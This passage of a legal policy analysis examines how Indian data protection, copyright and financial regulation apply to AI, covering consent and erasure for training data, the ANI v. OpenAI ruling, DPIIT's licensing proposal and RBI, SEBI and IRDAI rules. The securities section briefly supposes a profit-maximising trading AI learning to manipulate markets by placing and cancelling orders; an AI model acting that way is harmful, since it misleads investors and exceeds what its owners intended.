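Purpose limitation is harder to apply to general-purpose models. A shop that trains a chatbot can at least describe it in a notice, but a developer that trains a model for any task its future customers may think of has no comparably specific purpose to state. The principle is workable if "training a general-purpose language model" counts as a purpose, but people would then learn very little from the notice about what will happen to their data.

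### Bought records

A shop that obtains another retailer's customer records cannot rely on the consent those customers gave. They agreed, at most, to let the original retailer use their data to sell and deliver goods. Because the shop decides what to do with the records, it becomes a data fiduciary and needs its own legal basis, which in practice means asking each customer for consent.

If the retailer promises in a contract that it "has all necessary consents", the shop may be able to recover money from the retailer, but the shop still has to prove that each person received a notice and agreed to the training. The retailer also needed consent to disclose the records and had to ensure that they were complete, accurate and consistent.

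The Act will probably change company behaviour most when companies buy data, because someone selling a customer list can rarely produce the evidence a buyer would need.

### Erasing data after training

A customer can withdraw consent at any time, as easily as she gave it. The shop must then stop processing her data within a reasonable time and erase it, unless a law requires the shop to keep it. Withdrawal does not make the earlier training unlawful.

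Removing a chat from a chatbot trained on it is much harder than deleting the stored copy. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and one chat usually has a faint effect spread across many of them, so there is no separate entry to delete. The surest way to remove that effect is to retrain the model without the chat. Researchers have developed methods that need less computation, known as machine unlearning, but it is difficult to prove that they have worked. A filter can stop the chatbot from repeating the data but does not remove it from the model.

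Whether the shop has to do any of this depends on whether the model's weights are personal data, which the Act defines as data about an individual "who is identifiable by or in relation to such data". A customer has a good argument that the model contains her personal data if the chatbot can recite her address, but a weak one if her chat only slightly improved its replies. A sensible compromise would be for the shop to delete the stored chats at once, filter the chatbot's output, and leave the chats out the next time it trains the model. The Act's "reasonable time" might allow for that, but it was not written with retraining in mind.

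The right to request erasure is also limited to data that a person previously consented to let the company process. This has the odd result that people who never consented cannot use the right, as the table shows.

| Source | Consent needed from May 2027? | Can erasure be honoured after training? |
|---|---|---|
| A post in which the author discusses herself | No | The author has no right to it under the Act |
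| A public post about someone else | Yes, from the person discussed, unless a law required publication | She has no right to request it if she never consented; she can complain about unlawful processing |
| A chat with the shop | Yes, specifically for training | Yes for the stored copy; for the model, usually only by retraining |
| Records bought from a retailer | Yes, from each customer | As with the post about someone else; the shop can delete its files but would usually have to retrain the model |

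The right to see what data a company holds has the same limit, so the people least likely to know that a company has their data also have the weakest means of finding out.

### Research and other exemptions

The Act does not apply to processing "necessary for research, archiving or statistical purposes", as long as nobody uses the data to make a decision about a specific individual and the processing meets standards set in the rules. These include using no more data than necessary and keeping it secure.

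The Act does not define research or confine it to universities, so a company could argue that developing any new model counts as research. It could also argue that training a model, unlike lending or hiring, does not involve making decisions about individuals.

A broad reading of the research exemption is hard to accept because every developer runs experiments, so it would cancel most of the consent rules. A shop that trains a model on its customers' chats to build a product does not need those chats for research, even if it calls the project research. A laboratory that trains a model to study bias in Indian languages has a much better claim to the exemption. A model that starts as research and becomes a product a year later is a harder case, because the Act does not explain what happens when the purpose changes.

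The government can also exempt start-ups from giving notice, erasing data once its purpose has ended, and honouring the right of access. It cannot use this power to exempt them from obtaining consent, though it is hard to see how consent could be informed without a notice.

Section 17(5) grants a broader power, letting the government exempt a chosen class of companies from any provision of the Act for a stated period. The government can grant these exemptions until May 2032, five years after the section takes effect. It could therefore exempt AI developers from the consent rules by notification, without asking Parliament to amend the Act.

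Technology companies want wider exemptions for training, and privacy groups oppose them. The companies mainly argue that nobody can ask permission from every person mentioned on the public web, and that a strict rule would burden Indian developers more than foreign ones that have already trained on such data. Privacy groups argue that people write posts for other people to read, and that a blanket exemption would take away the little control they have over what companies make from their posts. MeitY's committee leaned towards the companies, naming data protection as an area for amendments "to encourage innovation".

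AI companies are right that separating what people post about themselves from what others post about them is unworkable at scale. This justifies a narrow exemption for incidental personal data on public pages, if developers remove identifying details and respect opt-out requests. It does not justify exempting private chats or purchased records, because the business that holds them knows whose data it has and can ask those people for consent.

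The state already has wide freedom to use personal data. It can process data to perform any function under Indian law, and the government can exempt chosen agencies from the whole Act on grounds such as security and public order. State bodies have no duty to erase data on request. A welfare department could probably train a fraud-detection model on claimants' files without asking them.

### Extra duties for large companies

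The government can designate a company as a "significant data fiduciary" because of the volume and sensitivity of the data it processes, or the risk to people's rights, elections or security. The company must then appoint a data protection officer based in India and an independent auditor. DSCI's *Insight Brief on DPDP Rules* lists the company's further duties under rule 13 as impact assessments, an annual audit, technical measures and keeping certain data in India, all from 13 May 2027.

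The technical measures include the closest thing the Act has to a rule on AI. A designated company must exercise due diligence to verify that its algorithmic software is not likely to pose a risk to the rights of the people whose data it processes. This is much narrower than a general duty to test AI systems. The rule lists operations such as hosting, displaying, storing and sharing data, but does not mention training. The rights are most naturally read as those in the Act, which include correction and erasure but no right against discrimination. A company could therefore check for these risks without testing whether its software treats women worse than men.

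Our online shop would probably be too small for designation. A large AI developer might argue that public posts should not count towards its volume of data, since the Act doesn't apply to them.

### Automated decisions

AK & Partners note that the Act has no separate regime for automated decisions. If a shop's chatbot refuses a customer a refund, the shop must have ensured that the data behind the decision was complete, accurate and consistent. The customer can have errors in that data corrected if she had consented to its use, but she cannot demand an explanation, insist that a person review the refusal, or object to a machine making the decision.

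These duties cover the data used to make a decision, but an AI system can make a bad decision from accurate data. For example, it might learn that customers from one district return more goods and start refusing refunds to all of them. This gap matters more in credit scoring, where much of the protection has to come from the RBI's rules for lenders.

The Act also drops the special category that the 2011 rules created for health, financial and biometric data. The sensitivity of data can still affect a penalty or a company's designation, but the basic consent rule is the same for medical records as for less sensitive personal data.

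### The Data Protection Board and its penalties

All of this depends on the Data Protection Board, which has no members. The Board has existed in law since 13 November 2025, and MeitY invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026. By 14 November the ministry had not finalised the appointments, an official told Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). That day MeitY launched a portal for companies to apply to register with the Board as consent managers. According to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026), the Board will assess the applications.

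The vacancies already matter to people with disputes. In August, Chaudhary (2026) wrote in *India's Data Protection Board* that courts were referring litigants to the Board in a growing number of decisions.

The Act calls the Board independent, but the central government appoints its members for renewable two-year terms and must approve its staff appointments. Members who want a second term therefore have a reason to avoid displeasing the government. Three of the five people on the committee that selects the chairperson are senior civil servants, including MeitY's own secretary, according to Bar and Bench's *MeitY notifies final Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*. Siddiqui (2026), in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?*, warns against assuming that a law creating a regulator also makes it independent. The concern is greater for AI training because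 the Board may have to investigate companies in which the government holds a stake. The government has been supporting four start-ups that build Indian models, with 60% of the support in the form of equity.

From May 2027 the Data Protection Board will be able to summon witnesses, inspect documents and issue binding directions. The power to issue directions is broad and might support an order to delete or retrain a model. But the Board can open an inquiry only after a complaint, a breach report, a government reference or a court's direction. This works for data leaks, which people tend to notice, but it is a poor way to police training because people usually don't know their data has been used. Anyone who does find out must complain to the company before going to the Board. Future of Privacy Forum adds that the Board cannot issue guidance or regulations, so it cannot tell developers in advance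 what counts as valid consent to training.

The maximum penalties depend on the type of breach:

- Rs 2.5 billion for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a data breach;
- Rs 2 billion for failing to report one, or for breaching the duties on children's data;
- Rs 1.5 billion for breaching the extra duties of large companies;
- Rs 500 million for most other breaches, including training on an adult's data without consent.

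A company that carelessly leaks its customers' chats risks five times the penalty of one that deliberately trains on them without permission. The Board can impose a penalty only if it finds the breach "significant", and the amounts do not rise with turnover. The maximum for training without permission, Rs 500 million (between $5 million and $6 million), would ruin a small shop but is a minor training cost for the largest AI companies. The government can, however, double the maximums by notification.

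Penalties under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act go to the government, and the Act gives the people affected no compensation. It also bars civil courts from hearing matters that fall within the Data Protection Board's powers. Section 43A of the Information Technology Act, the one provision that required companies to compensate people whose sensitive data they mishandled, ceases to apply on the day the new Act's main duties begin. A short amendment allowing the Board to award compensation would fix this.

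## Training AI models on copyrighted works

Copyright owners are better placed than people whose personal data ends up in a training set, because the Copyright Act, 1957 is fully in force and lets owners sue infringers for damages and ask a court to stop the copying. The Guidelines relied on the Act but acknowledged that it might need amending to cover training. In July 2026, a judge took the provisional view that the Act already lets a commercial developer train on freely available news articles without paying for them.

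### What the Act protects and permits

Section 14 gives the owner of a literary work the exclusive right to reproduce it, which includes storing it electronically. Anyone else who does so without permission infringes copyright under section 51, unless an exception in section 52 applies. Copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts, so a newspaper may report in its own words an earthquake that another newspaper has already covered.

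To train a language model, a developer downloads and stores articles, then converts them into tokens, short fragments of text represented as numbers. The training software adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions of the next token. Mondaq's *India's first GenAI litigation and the case for a statutory licensing model* treats whether this counts as copying under copyright law as the central question in the dispute. Developers can argue that it doesn't, since nobody reads the copies and the model isn't meant to store the articles. This argument is reasonable for the finished weights but weak for the dataset, because the developer has to store the articles before converting them, and section 14 of the Copyright Act makes no exception for copies that nobody reads.

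Section 52 permits transient or incidental storage during electronic transmission, or while providing links and access to material. Internet providers and search engines benefit most from this exception. Mahajan (2025), in *ANI v. Open AI*, argued that the exception would be a weak defence for generative AI because of how developers store and process data. That seems right, since a developer may keep a dataset for months and use it for several models.

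The more promising exception is fair dealing, in section 52(1)(a). It covers three purposes: private or personal use, including research; criticism or review; and reporting current events. American courts can consider any purpose under fair use, but an Indian defendant must first fit within one of these three. Training is neither a review nor a news report, so a developer has to rely on the first, which seems to fit a student photocopying a chapter better than a company building a product for millions of customers. SCC Online's *Who Owns the Harvest?* (2026) argues that section 52 leaves no room for commercial training.

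The fair dealing clause also excludes computer programmes. A company that trains a coding model on other people's software therefore cannot rely on this clause, and would need a licence or a different exception.

### ANI's case against OpenAI

Asian News International (ANI), a news agency, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024. It was the first Indian media organisation to do so, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). ANI claimed that OpenAI had copied its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT and that ChatGPT reproduced them in its answers. ANI asked for an interim injunction to stop OpenAI from using its content until the trial ended.

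OpenAI replied that it had trained its models outside India, that ANI's articles were openly available, and that any copying was fair dealing. Publishers, digital news companies and the music industry intervened for ANI, and three technology groups for OpenAI. The judge, Amit Bansal, held 32 hearings before reserving judgment in March 2026, according to CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*.

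On 24 July 2026 he refused the injunction. The table gives the four questions he framed, as AZB & Partners' *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026) sets them out, with his provisional answers.

| Question | Provisional answer |
|---|---|
| Does storing ANI's news to train ChatGPT infringe its copyright? | Storage is reproduction, but an exception covers it |
| Does using ANI's material to generate answers infringe its copyright? | ANI's examples did not show that it does |
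| Is OpenAI's use fair dealing under section 52? | Yes |
| Can Indian courts hear the case when OpenAI's servers are in the United States? | Yes |

### Why the judge found the training fair

The judge first considered whether training served a permitted purpose. ANI argued that a commercial company could not claim "private or personal use". The judge disagreed, because Parliament had expressly excluded commercial use from some other exceptions in section 52 but not from this one. He held that "private" use could include a company's use, and that OpenAI's use was private because only its models had access to the stored articles. He also held that "research" could include machine learning.

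The point about commercial use is the strongest of these. Geist (2026), in *From CCH to ChatGPT*, traces it to a 2004 Supreme Court of Canada decision that lawyers doing research for paying clients could rely on fair dealing. The reading of "private" is much harder to accept, because almost any company that copies material onto an internal server could say that outsiders have no access to it. A music streaming service had failed with a similar defence in an earlier case, *Tips Industries v. Wynk*, which the judge had to distinguish on the ground that the service passed the songs on to its customers.

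The judge then asked whether the dealing was fair, using three questions of his own: whether OpenAI had used the articles only for training, whether that use harmed ANI commercially, and whether ChatGPT served the public interest. He answered all three in OpenAI's favour. On commercial harm, ANI had produced no evidence of lost subscribers or revenue. He added that ChatGPT was no substitute for a news agency because it does many other things, such as translation, and gives only a summary of the news with a link.

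That last argument is weak, because a supermarket sells many things besides bread and still competes with the bakery next door. A reader satisfied with the summary has no reason to follow the link. But ANI had to prove its losses, and a publisher with figures on lost traffic or cancelled subscriptions might well get a different result.

### What ANI failed to show

ANI's evidence on ChatGPT's answers was flawed because its sample articles were published after the models' training data ended, in April 2022 for GPT-4 and April 2024 for GPT-4o. ChatGPT therefore could not have memorised the articles. It had more likely found them through live search, called retrieval-augmented generation, and ANI had not argued that retrieval itself infringed copyright. Even when ANI used prompts designed to extract its text, the answers were not substantially similar to the articles.

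According to Srivastava's *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news to train*, the court found that answers produced by retrieval do not infringe copyright. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* gives a narrower and more careful account, in which the judge cleared only the answers in front of him and did not rule on retrieval in general. Whether retrieval infringes copyright matters a great deal to news publishers, because people often want today's news, which a model cannot have learned in training.

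The training claim had the same flaw, because ANI had not shown that any of its sample articles was in the training data. The judge considered fair dealing only because OpenAI admitted storing ANI's works at least temporarily. India's first ruling on AI training is therefore based on OpenAI's admission, with very little evidence about what it copied or how long it kept the copies.

The judge could have refused the injunction without deciding whether training was fair. ANI had not blocked OpenAI's web crawlers, the programs that collect pages. In October 2024 it had offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million, which suggested that money would be an adequate remedy if ANI won at trial. An injunction would have affected millions of ChatGPT users. The licence offer could have helped ANI as evidence that OpenAI's free use was depriving it of a fee, but the judge treated it only as a sign that ANI's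 loss could be measured.

His findings have no bearing on the final outcome of the suit, but they matter because, as SpicyIP's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) points out, interim orders in Indian intellectual property cases often have far more influence than their formal status suggests. AZB & Partners suggest that his reading of "research" might guide the interpretation of the research exemption in the DPDP Act, although they also give reasons to treat the two laws separately.

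The ruling does not cover pirated or paywalled works. AZB & Partners advise owners to use paywalls and block crawlers. That is sensible for a newspaper that controls its own website, but an illustrator whose pictures appear on hundreds of other people's pages can't do either.

### The appeals and training abroad

Both sides have challenged the ruling. ANI argues that section 52 lists specific exceptions and does not allow commercial exploitation on this scale. On 15 September 2026, two judges of the same court asked OpenAI to respond and listed the appeal for 5 December. They refused to restrain the company before hearing from it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI vs ANI* (2026).

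The court ruled for OpenAI on fair dealing but found that Indian copyright law applies to its training. OpenAI asked the court to overturn the latter finding on 21 November, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on either challenge by early December.

Justice Bansal described storage on American servers as only the last step in a chain that began with access to ANI's articles from India. He reasoned that companies could otherwise avoid Indian law by moving their servers. OpenAI replies that accessing an article does not infringe copyright, and that all the copying took place abroad.

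OpenAI has a good textual argument that the Copyright Act does not cover training done abroad, because copyright is territorial and section 14 reserves the copying itself to the owner. But accepting that argument would have the odd result that an Indian start-up training in Bengaluru would have to comply with the Act, while a foreign company could train on the same articles abroad and sell its chatbot to the same customers. Indian publishers could still sue in India over the chatbot's answers, but they might have to go to a foreign court to challenge the training.

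### The commerce ministry's licensing proposal

On 28 April 2025, while the case was being argued, the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which handles copyright within the commerce ministry, appointed an eight-member committee to check whether existing law was still sufficient. In February 2024, the ministry had maintained that it was, and that developers needed permission for commercial uses outside fair dealing, according to *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*.

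The committee published the first part of its working paper on 8 December 2025. According to AI Spectrum India's *DPIIT publishes first part of working paper on AI-copyright interface*, the committee considered exceptions with and without a right for owners to opt out, voluntary licences, and collective licences negotiated by industry bodies. It rejected them all. A month earlier, the Guidelines, from another government committee, had leaned towards the opposite policy, an exception for text and data mining.

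DPIIT's committee proposed a compulsory licence. Developers could train, without the owner's permission, on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and owners would have a legal right to payment. Bansal (2025) reported in *DPIIT Committee Proposes Mandatory AI Licensing Model With Royalties And No Opt-Out* that owners could not refuse.

Developers would pay royalties only after launching a commercial product, according to Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025). A university that trained a model and never sold it would owe nothing. The royalties would depend on revenue and apply retroactively, according to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*, so companies already selling AI products would have to pay for past training.

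The committee favoured a royalty set as a percentage of the AI system's worldwide revenue and left the rate to a government-appointed body. For illustration, suppose the rate is 1% and a foreign developer earns Rs 100 billion a year from a chatbot, Rs 5 billion of it in India. The developer would owe Rs 1 billion, or a fifth of its Indian revenue. If the royalty applied only to Indian revenue, it would owe Rs 50 million. The choice of base could easily matter more than the rate, and a charge on worldwide revenue would give a company with few Indian customers a strong reason to leave India.

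A new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the royalties. Its members would be organisations representing different kinds of creators, such as musicians or authors, and they would pass the royalties on to those creators. Creators who didn't belong to one of these organisations could register their works to claim a share.

Dividing the money fairly would be the hardest part. When a radio station plays a song, it can record the title and pay the songwriter. A model's answer may depend slightly on millions of works, and there is no reliable way to measure how much each contributed. The collective would have to use a rough formula, which would probably favour industries that already have strong organisations, such as music, over bloggers and freelance illustrators, many of whom have nobody to represent them.

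### Who should pay, if anyone

Publishers and artists argue that developers already pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and should also pay for the good writing and pictures without which their models would be much worse. The harm also differs from that of ordinary copying, because a model can compete with the people whose work trained it. An illustrator may lose commissions to an image generator that never reproduces one of her drawings. Many owners still dislike a compulsory licence, since it stops them from refusing or negotiating a better price.

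AI companies reply that a model learns patterns from works, and that copyright has never given anyone a monopoly over facts or style. They also argue that nobody could negotiate with every copyright owner on the web. Justice Bansal accepted much of this, finding that developing language models would be economically unviable if training required licences from many sources. DPIIT wants a single licence so that developers don't have to negotiate hundreds. Thyagarajan presents his view in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* as a disagreement with DPIIT, but they differ mainly on whether developers should pay at all.

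Supporters of an exception want Parliament to allow training, at least on works that developers can lawfully access. Their best argument is that an exception would give developers certainty. A start-up cannot plan around a provisional ruling that an appeal court may reverse, and it cannot afford to fight a long lawsuit or pay out a share of its revenue while it is making a loss. An exception could also carry conditions, such as respecting opt-outs, that fair dealing does not clearly impose. Scaria (2026) questions the royalty in the title of his paper, *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* He was one of two independent advisers to the court in ANI's case, and Geist credits him with proposing the framework that the judge used for fair dealing.

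Whether the royalty is a tax depends partly on that case. DPIIT's paper left open whether training infringes copyright, as Sudheendra observes in *ANI v OpenAI*. If training does infringe, the royalty pays owners for a right they already have. If it is fair dealing, owners have nothing to license, and Parliament would be creating a new charge on AI companies to support creators. That might be a good policy, but it would need evidence of how much income creators are losing, which ANI could not provide even for itself.

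A conditional exception seems the better first step. It should cover only lawfully obtained works, let owners opt out in a way that still applies when the work appears on other websites, and leave developers liable when their models reproduce protected text. The weakness is that small creators may not know they can opt out. If Indian publishers or artists can later show substantial losses, a royalty would be easier to justify and its rate easier to set.

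Either choice would require Parliament to amend the Copyright Act, but not to pass a separate AI law. Parliament made a similar change in 2012, when it gave broadcasters a statutory licence to play music in return for royalties. It had not amended the Act to cover AI training by 5 August 2026, according to AZB & Partners, so Justice Bansal's provisional ruling remained the working rule for developers.

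## AI in lending, securities trading and insurance

Financial regulators can demand evidence on behalf of people who deal with banks, brokers and insurers. At least in principle, this puts those people in a better position than a publisher that suspects an AI developer of copying its articles. The publisher has to gather the evidence and bring the lawsuit itself.

The RBI licenses banks and registers non-bank lenders, SEBI registers stockbrokers and investment advisers, and the Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority (IRDAI) registers insurers. Each regulator can inspect the firms it supervises, give them binding directions, fine them and, in serious cases, stop them from operating. The main statutes behind these powers date from 1934 to 1999, and they apply regardless of the technology a firm uses.

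Finance is therefore the committee's best example of governing AI through existing law. By early December 2026, though, SEBI appeared to be the only one of the three regulators with a binding rule specific to AI, and that rule is very short.

### The FREE-AI report

In December 2024 the RBI set up a committee on AI in finance, chaired by Pushpak Bhattacharyya of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. The RBI published the committee's report, *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework* (2025), on 13 August 2025. It is usually called FREE-AI, short for Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence. The Guidelines took their seven principles from this report.

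The committee drew on a survey of 612 banks, non-bank lenders and other supervised firms, which held almost 90% of the sector's assets. Only 127 of them, or about 21%, were using or developing AI, and most of their systems were fairly simple. About 16% of their AI applications were for customer support and about 14% were for credit underwriting, which is deciding who gets a loan and on what terms.

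Safeguards were weak among the firms using AI. Only about 15% of them used tools for interpreting a model's decisions, and about 18% kept audit logs. Without a log, neither the lender nor an inspector can easily reconstruct why a model refused someone a loan months earlier. The 21% figure understates how many customers AI affects, because the largest banks were the most likely to use it. Adoption has probably risen a good deal since then.

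The committee made 26 recommendations. According to Law.asia's *RBI issues FREE-AI framework as roadmap for finance sector*, the committee wanted every regulated firm to have a board-approved AI policy, and audits and consumer protection measures specific to AI. Firms would cover AI risks in vendor contracts and report AI failures to the RBI, which could then warn other firms.

The committee's most contentious recommendation was that supervisors be lenient about a first or one-off error if the firm had proper safeguards in place, because AI systems work on probabilities and will sometimes be wrong. This leniency would not cover repeated breaches, gross negligence or failure to fix a known problem. The firm would still be liable for customers' losses.

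The argument for leniency is that a bank that expects a fine for every error will hide its errors, and the RBI will learn nothing from them. But a faulty model could wrongly refuse 20,000 applicants in a week, and the supervisor could treat that as one first-time error. Keeping the lender liable doesn't help much, because people who are refused a loan seldom find out that a model was faulty. It would be better to grant leniency only if the lender traces the people affected and reopens their applications.

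### What the RBI has done with the recommendations

A committee's report does not bind banks. The RBI published draft guidance on model risks on 24 June 2026, according to its press release *RBI issues draft ‘Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management’* (2026). It issued the final version on 3 December.

The Reserve Bank of India's (RBI) final guidance on model risk covers banks, non-bank lenders and credit bureaus, among others. Firms remain accountable for the results of every model they use, including those they buy, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). They should validate a bought model independently even if the vendor supplies a certificate. A committee of the board should approve high-risk models, and staff should be able to override an AI system or switch it off. Business Today's *RBI wants banks to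 have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) used the press's term for this last measure.

Vinod Kothari Consultants' *RBI’s Draft Model Risk Management Guidelines, 2026* notes that the draft's definition of a model includes spreadsheets that materially affect decisions. A lender therefore can't avoid the guidelines by claiming that its scoring tool isn't AI.

The guidance is legally much weaker. The June draft of the RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) frames almost every duty as something a firm "should" do, and the RBI's binding directions prevail if the two conflict. An earlier draft from August 2024 covered only credit models but was stricter. Lenders would have had to bring new models into line within three months and validate existing ones within six, according to a summary of the RBI's *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit*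 (2024).

| FREE-AI recommendation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI policy approved by the board | In the guidance, as a board-approved framework for all models |
| Oversight of vendors | In the guidance; binding outsourcing rules also cover some vendors |
| Reporting AI failures to the RBI | No binding duty specific to AI; the June draft only had firms review incidents internally |
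| Consumer protection specific to AI | Partly in the June draft, which had firms warn customers that they were dealing with AI |
| Leniency towards first errors | No published rule adopts it |

None of these recommendations appears to have become a binding rule written for AI. The guidance still has some use because the RBI inspects banks, and a bank that had ignored the RBI's principles would struggle to explain a failure. But an applicant harmed by a model cannot rely on an inspector's disapproval. EconoTimes reported that the RBI may issue further AI requirements but gave no timetable.

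Under the Reserve Bank of India's (RBI) draft guidance on model risk management, each lender sets its own thresholds for how explainable a model must be, with higher ones for decisions that significantly affect customers. If a model cannot fully meet them, the lender may still use it with extra testing, monitoring and limits. *Brief on RBI’s Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026), by the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, therefore overstates the rule when it describes explainability as "a hard requirement".

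### Who answers for an algorithm in the securities market

SEBI acted before the RBI and issued a formal regulation. The law firm Fox Mandal reports that SEBI consulted on the proposal in November 2024, its board approved it in December, and the rule took effect on 10 February 2025. Until then, SEBI had required firms to report their use of AI but had not settled who was responsible for it.

SEBI added regulation 16C through the *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Intermediaries) (Amendment) Regulations, 2025* (2025). The regulation makes a firm that SEBI regulates "solely responsible" for the security of investors' data, the AI output it relies on and its compliance with the law, as SCC Online explains. This applies whether the firm built the AI tool or bought it. SEBI made a similar change for stock exchanges and clearing corporations, according to AZB & Partners' *SEBI Introduces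 Provisions in Relation to Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Suppose an investment adviser's software recommends a risky small-company fund to a retired teacher who has asked for safe investments. Under the AI rule, the adviser cannot answer SEBI by blaming the software company, although it may be able to recover money from that company under their contract. The teacher does not automatically get her losses back, because a fund can fall in value even after good advice. But she has a strong complaint under an older rule that requires advisers to recommend investments that suit the client, which this fund plainly did not.

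SEBI has not yet issued its broader AI guidelines. In June 2025 it consulted on principles for governing and testing AI models, telling clients about them, avoiding bias and protecting data, with lighter treatment for tools that firms use only internally. In August 2026 its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said the planned guidelines would place clear responsibility on regulated firms, according to Business Standard's *Sebi to overhaul SME framework, tighten accountability for AI, ML tools* (2026). Those firms already had that responsibility under regulation 16C.

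In mid-November Pandey said the guidelines would come soon and would include disclosures and a "human-in-the-loop" approach to critical decisions, as Business Standard's *Sebi plans AI guardrails for capital markets, focus on investor protection* (2026) reported. On 21 November, seventeen months after the consultation, SEBI was still preparing them, according to Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026).

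Human review is sensible for investment advice, where a person can spend ten minutes checking a recommendation. A program that sends thousands of orders a second is too fast for that kind of review, so people are more useful setting its limits beforehand and studying what it did afterwards.

The Guidelines also named the use of AI to manipulate securities markets, an area where the law is strong. An AI system trained only to maximise profit might learn to place large orders and cancel them before anyone can trade, which misleads other investors about demand. Its owner may not have intended this, but ignorance is a poor defence because SEBI can take civil action for market manipulation without proving a guilty mind.

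SEBI can also act on a large scale. In July 2025 it temporarily barred the American trading firm Jane Street from Indian markets and impounded about Rs 48.4 billion in alleged unlawful gains. Jane Street denied manipulating the market and appealed. AI was not central to the case, but few other Indian authorities could have impounded that much money before a trial.

### Insurance

IRDAI appears to have issued no binding rules specifically for AI as of early December 2026. It relies on general rules about cybersecurity, selling policies and handling claims, some of which suit AI well.

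A circular that IRDAI issued in May 2024 limits how health insurers can use AI, although it does not mention AI. An insurer may not reject a claim without approval from an internal committee, and it must refer the customer to the policy terms it relied on. An insurer can therefore use AI to flag a claim for a knee operation as suspicious, but the software cannot make the final decision to refuse it.

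The safeguard depends on how carefully the committee reviews each rejection. If three people have to approve several hundred rejections in an afternoon, they will probably accept whatever the software recommends. In its guidance, the RBI asks lenders to guard against this tendency, known as automation bias, and against fatigue among reviewers. IRDAI could usefully give insurers the same advice.

The circular also does little for someone whose premium rises because a model rates her a bad risk. The insurer has not rejected a claim, so the committee has nothing to review. She can switch insurers, but that helps less if several of them buy their scores from the same vendor.

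### One refused loan

A tailor applies through an app for a loan of Rs 100,000 to buy two sewing machines. The company behind the app passes her application to a bank, which scores it with a model bought from a software vendor. Within a minute, she learns through the app that the bank has refused the loan. The duties below come from RBI rules and the 2026 guidance, including the June draft.

| Step | Duty | Legal force |
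|---|---|---|
| The app collects her data | The bank must ensure that the app takes only what it needs, with her consent, and stays out of her contact list and call logs | Binding: digital lending directions |
| The bank buys the model | It should investigate the vendor, validate the model itself and secure audit rights | Mostly guidance |
| The model scores her | The bank should test it for unfair treatment of customer groups and be able to explain its results | Guidance |
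| The bank refuses | It must give her the main reasons in writing | Binding: fair practices code |
| She complains | The app and the bank must have an officer who handles complaints | Binding: digital lending directions |

The bank is responsible for the app as well as the model, because the app's company acts as the bank's agent. This helps the tailor, because she can pursue one institution, which could lose its licence, and doesn't need to know that the vendor exists.

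The binding duties apply mostly at the beginning and end of the process. In the middle, where a model can go wrong in ways specific to AI, protection depends on guidance. The binding rules on outsourcing may not help there, because they largely exclude software that a bank buys on licence or subscription.

A rejected loan applicant is entitled to learn fairly little about the decision. The bank may well satisfy its duty to give the main reasons by citing a "low credit score", without saying which facts counted against the applicant. The explainability provisions in the June draft are about whether the bank understands its model, and they give the applicant no right to the explanation. The main duties of the DPDP Act, which begin in May 2027, will not create that right either.

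She would be worse off if the app had sent her application to a non-bank lender, since the fair practices code for those lenders has no equivalent duty to explain a refusal. This difference is hard to defend, given that many people borrow through apps because banks have turned them away.

A loan applicant who wants to challenge a model's decision can often best start with her credit report. Under the Credit Information Companies (Regulation) Act, 2005, she can ask the lender for a copy of the report it obtained about her. If the report lists a debt she has already repaid, she can have it corrected, and the lender or credit bureau owes her Rs 100 a day if it takes longer than 30 days to resolve her complaint. This works well for factual errors, but it doesn't help if the report is accurate and the model has learned to give tailors like her lower scores.

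A loan applicant who believes that a bank's AI model treats women worse than men can cite the Reserve Bank of India's rule against discriminating by sex, caste or religion in lending. But a model can discriminate without using any of these categories, for example by giving lower scores to people who work part-time or live in certain neighbourhoods. To show this, the applicant would need the results for thousands of other applicants, which only the bank has.

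An applicant who is refused a loan must first complain to the bank. If the bank rejects the complaint or doesn't reply within 30 days, the applicant can go to the RBI's ombudsman for free. Since 2021, however, the ombudsman scheme has excluded disputes about a lender's commercial judgment. An ombudsman can consider a complaint that the bank gave no reasons or that an app copied the applicant's contacts, but will probably treat the refusal itself as a commercial judgment.

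Reserve Bank of India (RBI) inspectors can ask a bank for its loan refusal rates by sex and district, and for the tests it ran on its lending model before using it. This is the greatest strength of regulation by sector, because no court or consumer forum can routinely make such checks. However, a refused applicant will not learn whether anyone has made them.

The RBI could fix most of this by issuing a direction, without waiting for Parliament. It could require all lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal and to have a person reconsider the application on request. Under the June draft, customers who deal directly with an AI system should be able to ask for human help. This comes close, but a lender could satisfy that provision by having an employee read out the same refusal.

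### Vendors that the regulators do not license

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) can inspect a bank but has no general power over the software company that sold it a model, so it works through the contracts between them. Under the June draft, a lender should obtain enough documentation to validate the model, and audit rights for itself and its supervisor. If the vendor won't disclose enough, the lender should take precautions such as limiting its use of the model.

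A large bank can probably negotiate these terms, but a small co-operative bank that rents a model from a global AI company has almost no bargaining power and may have no staff who could understand the documents if it got them.

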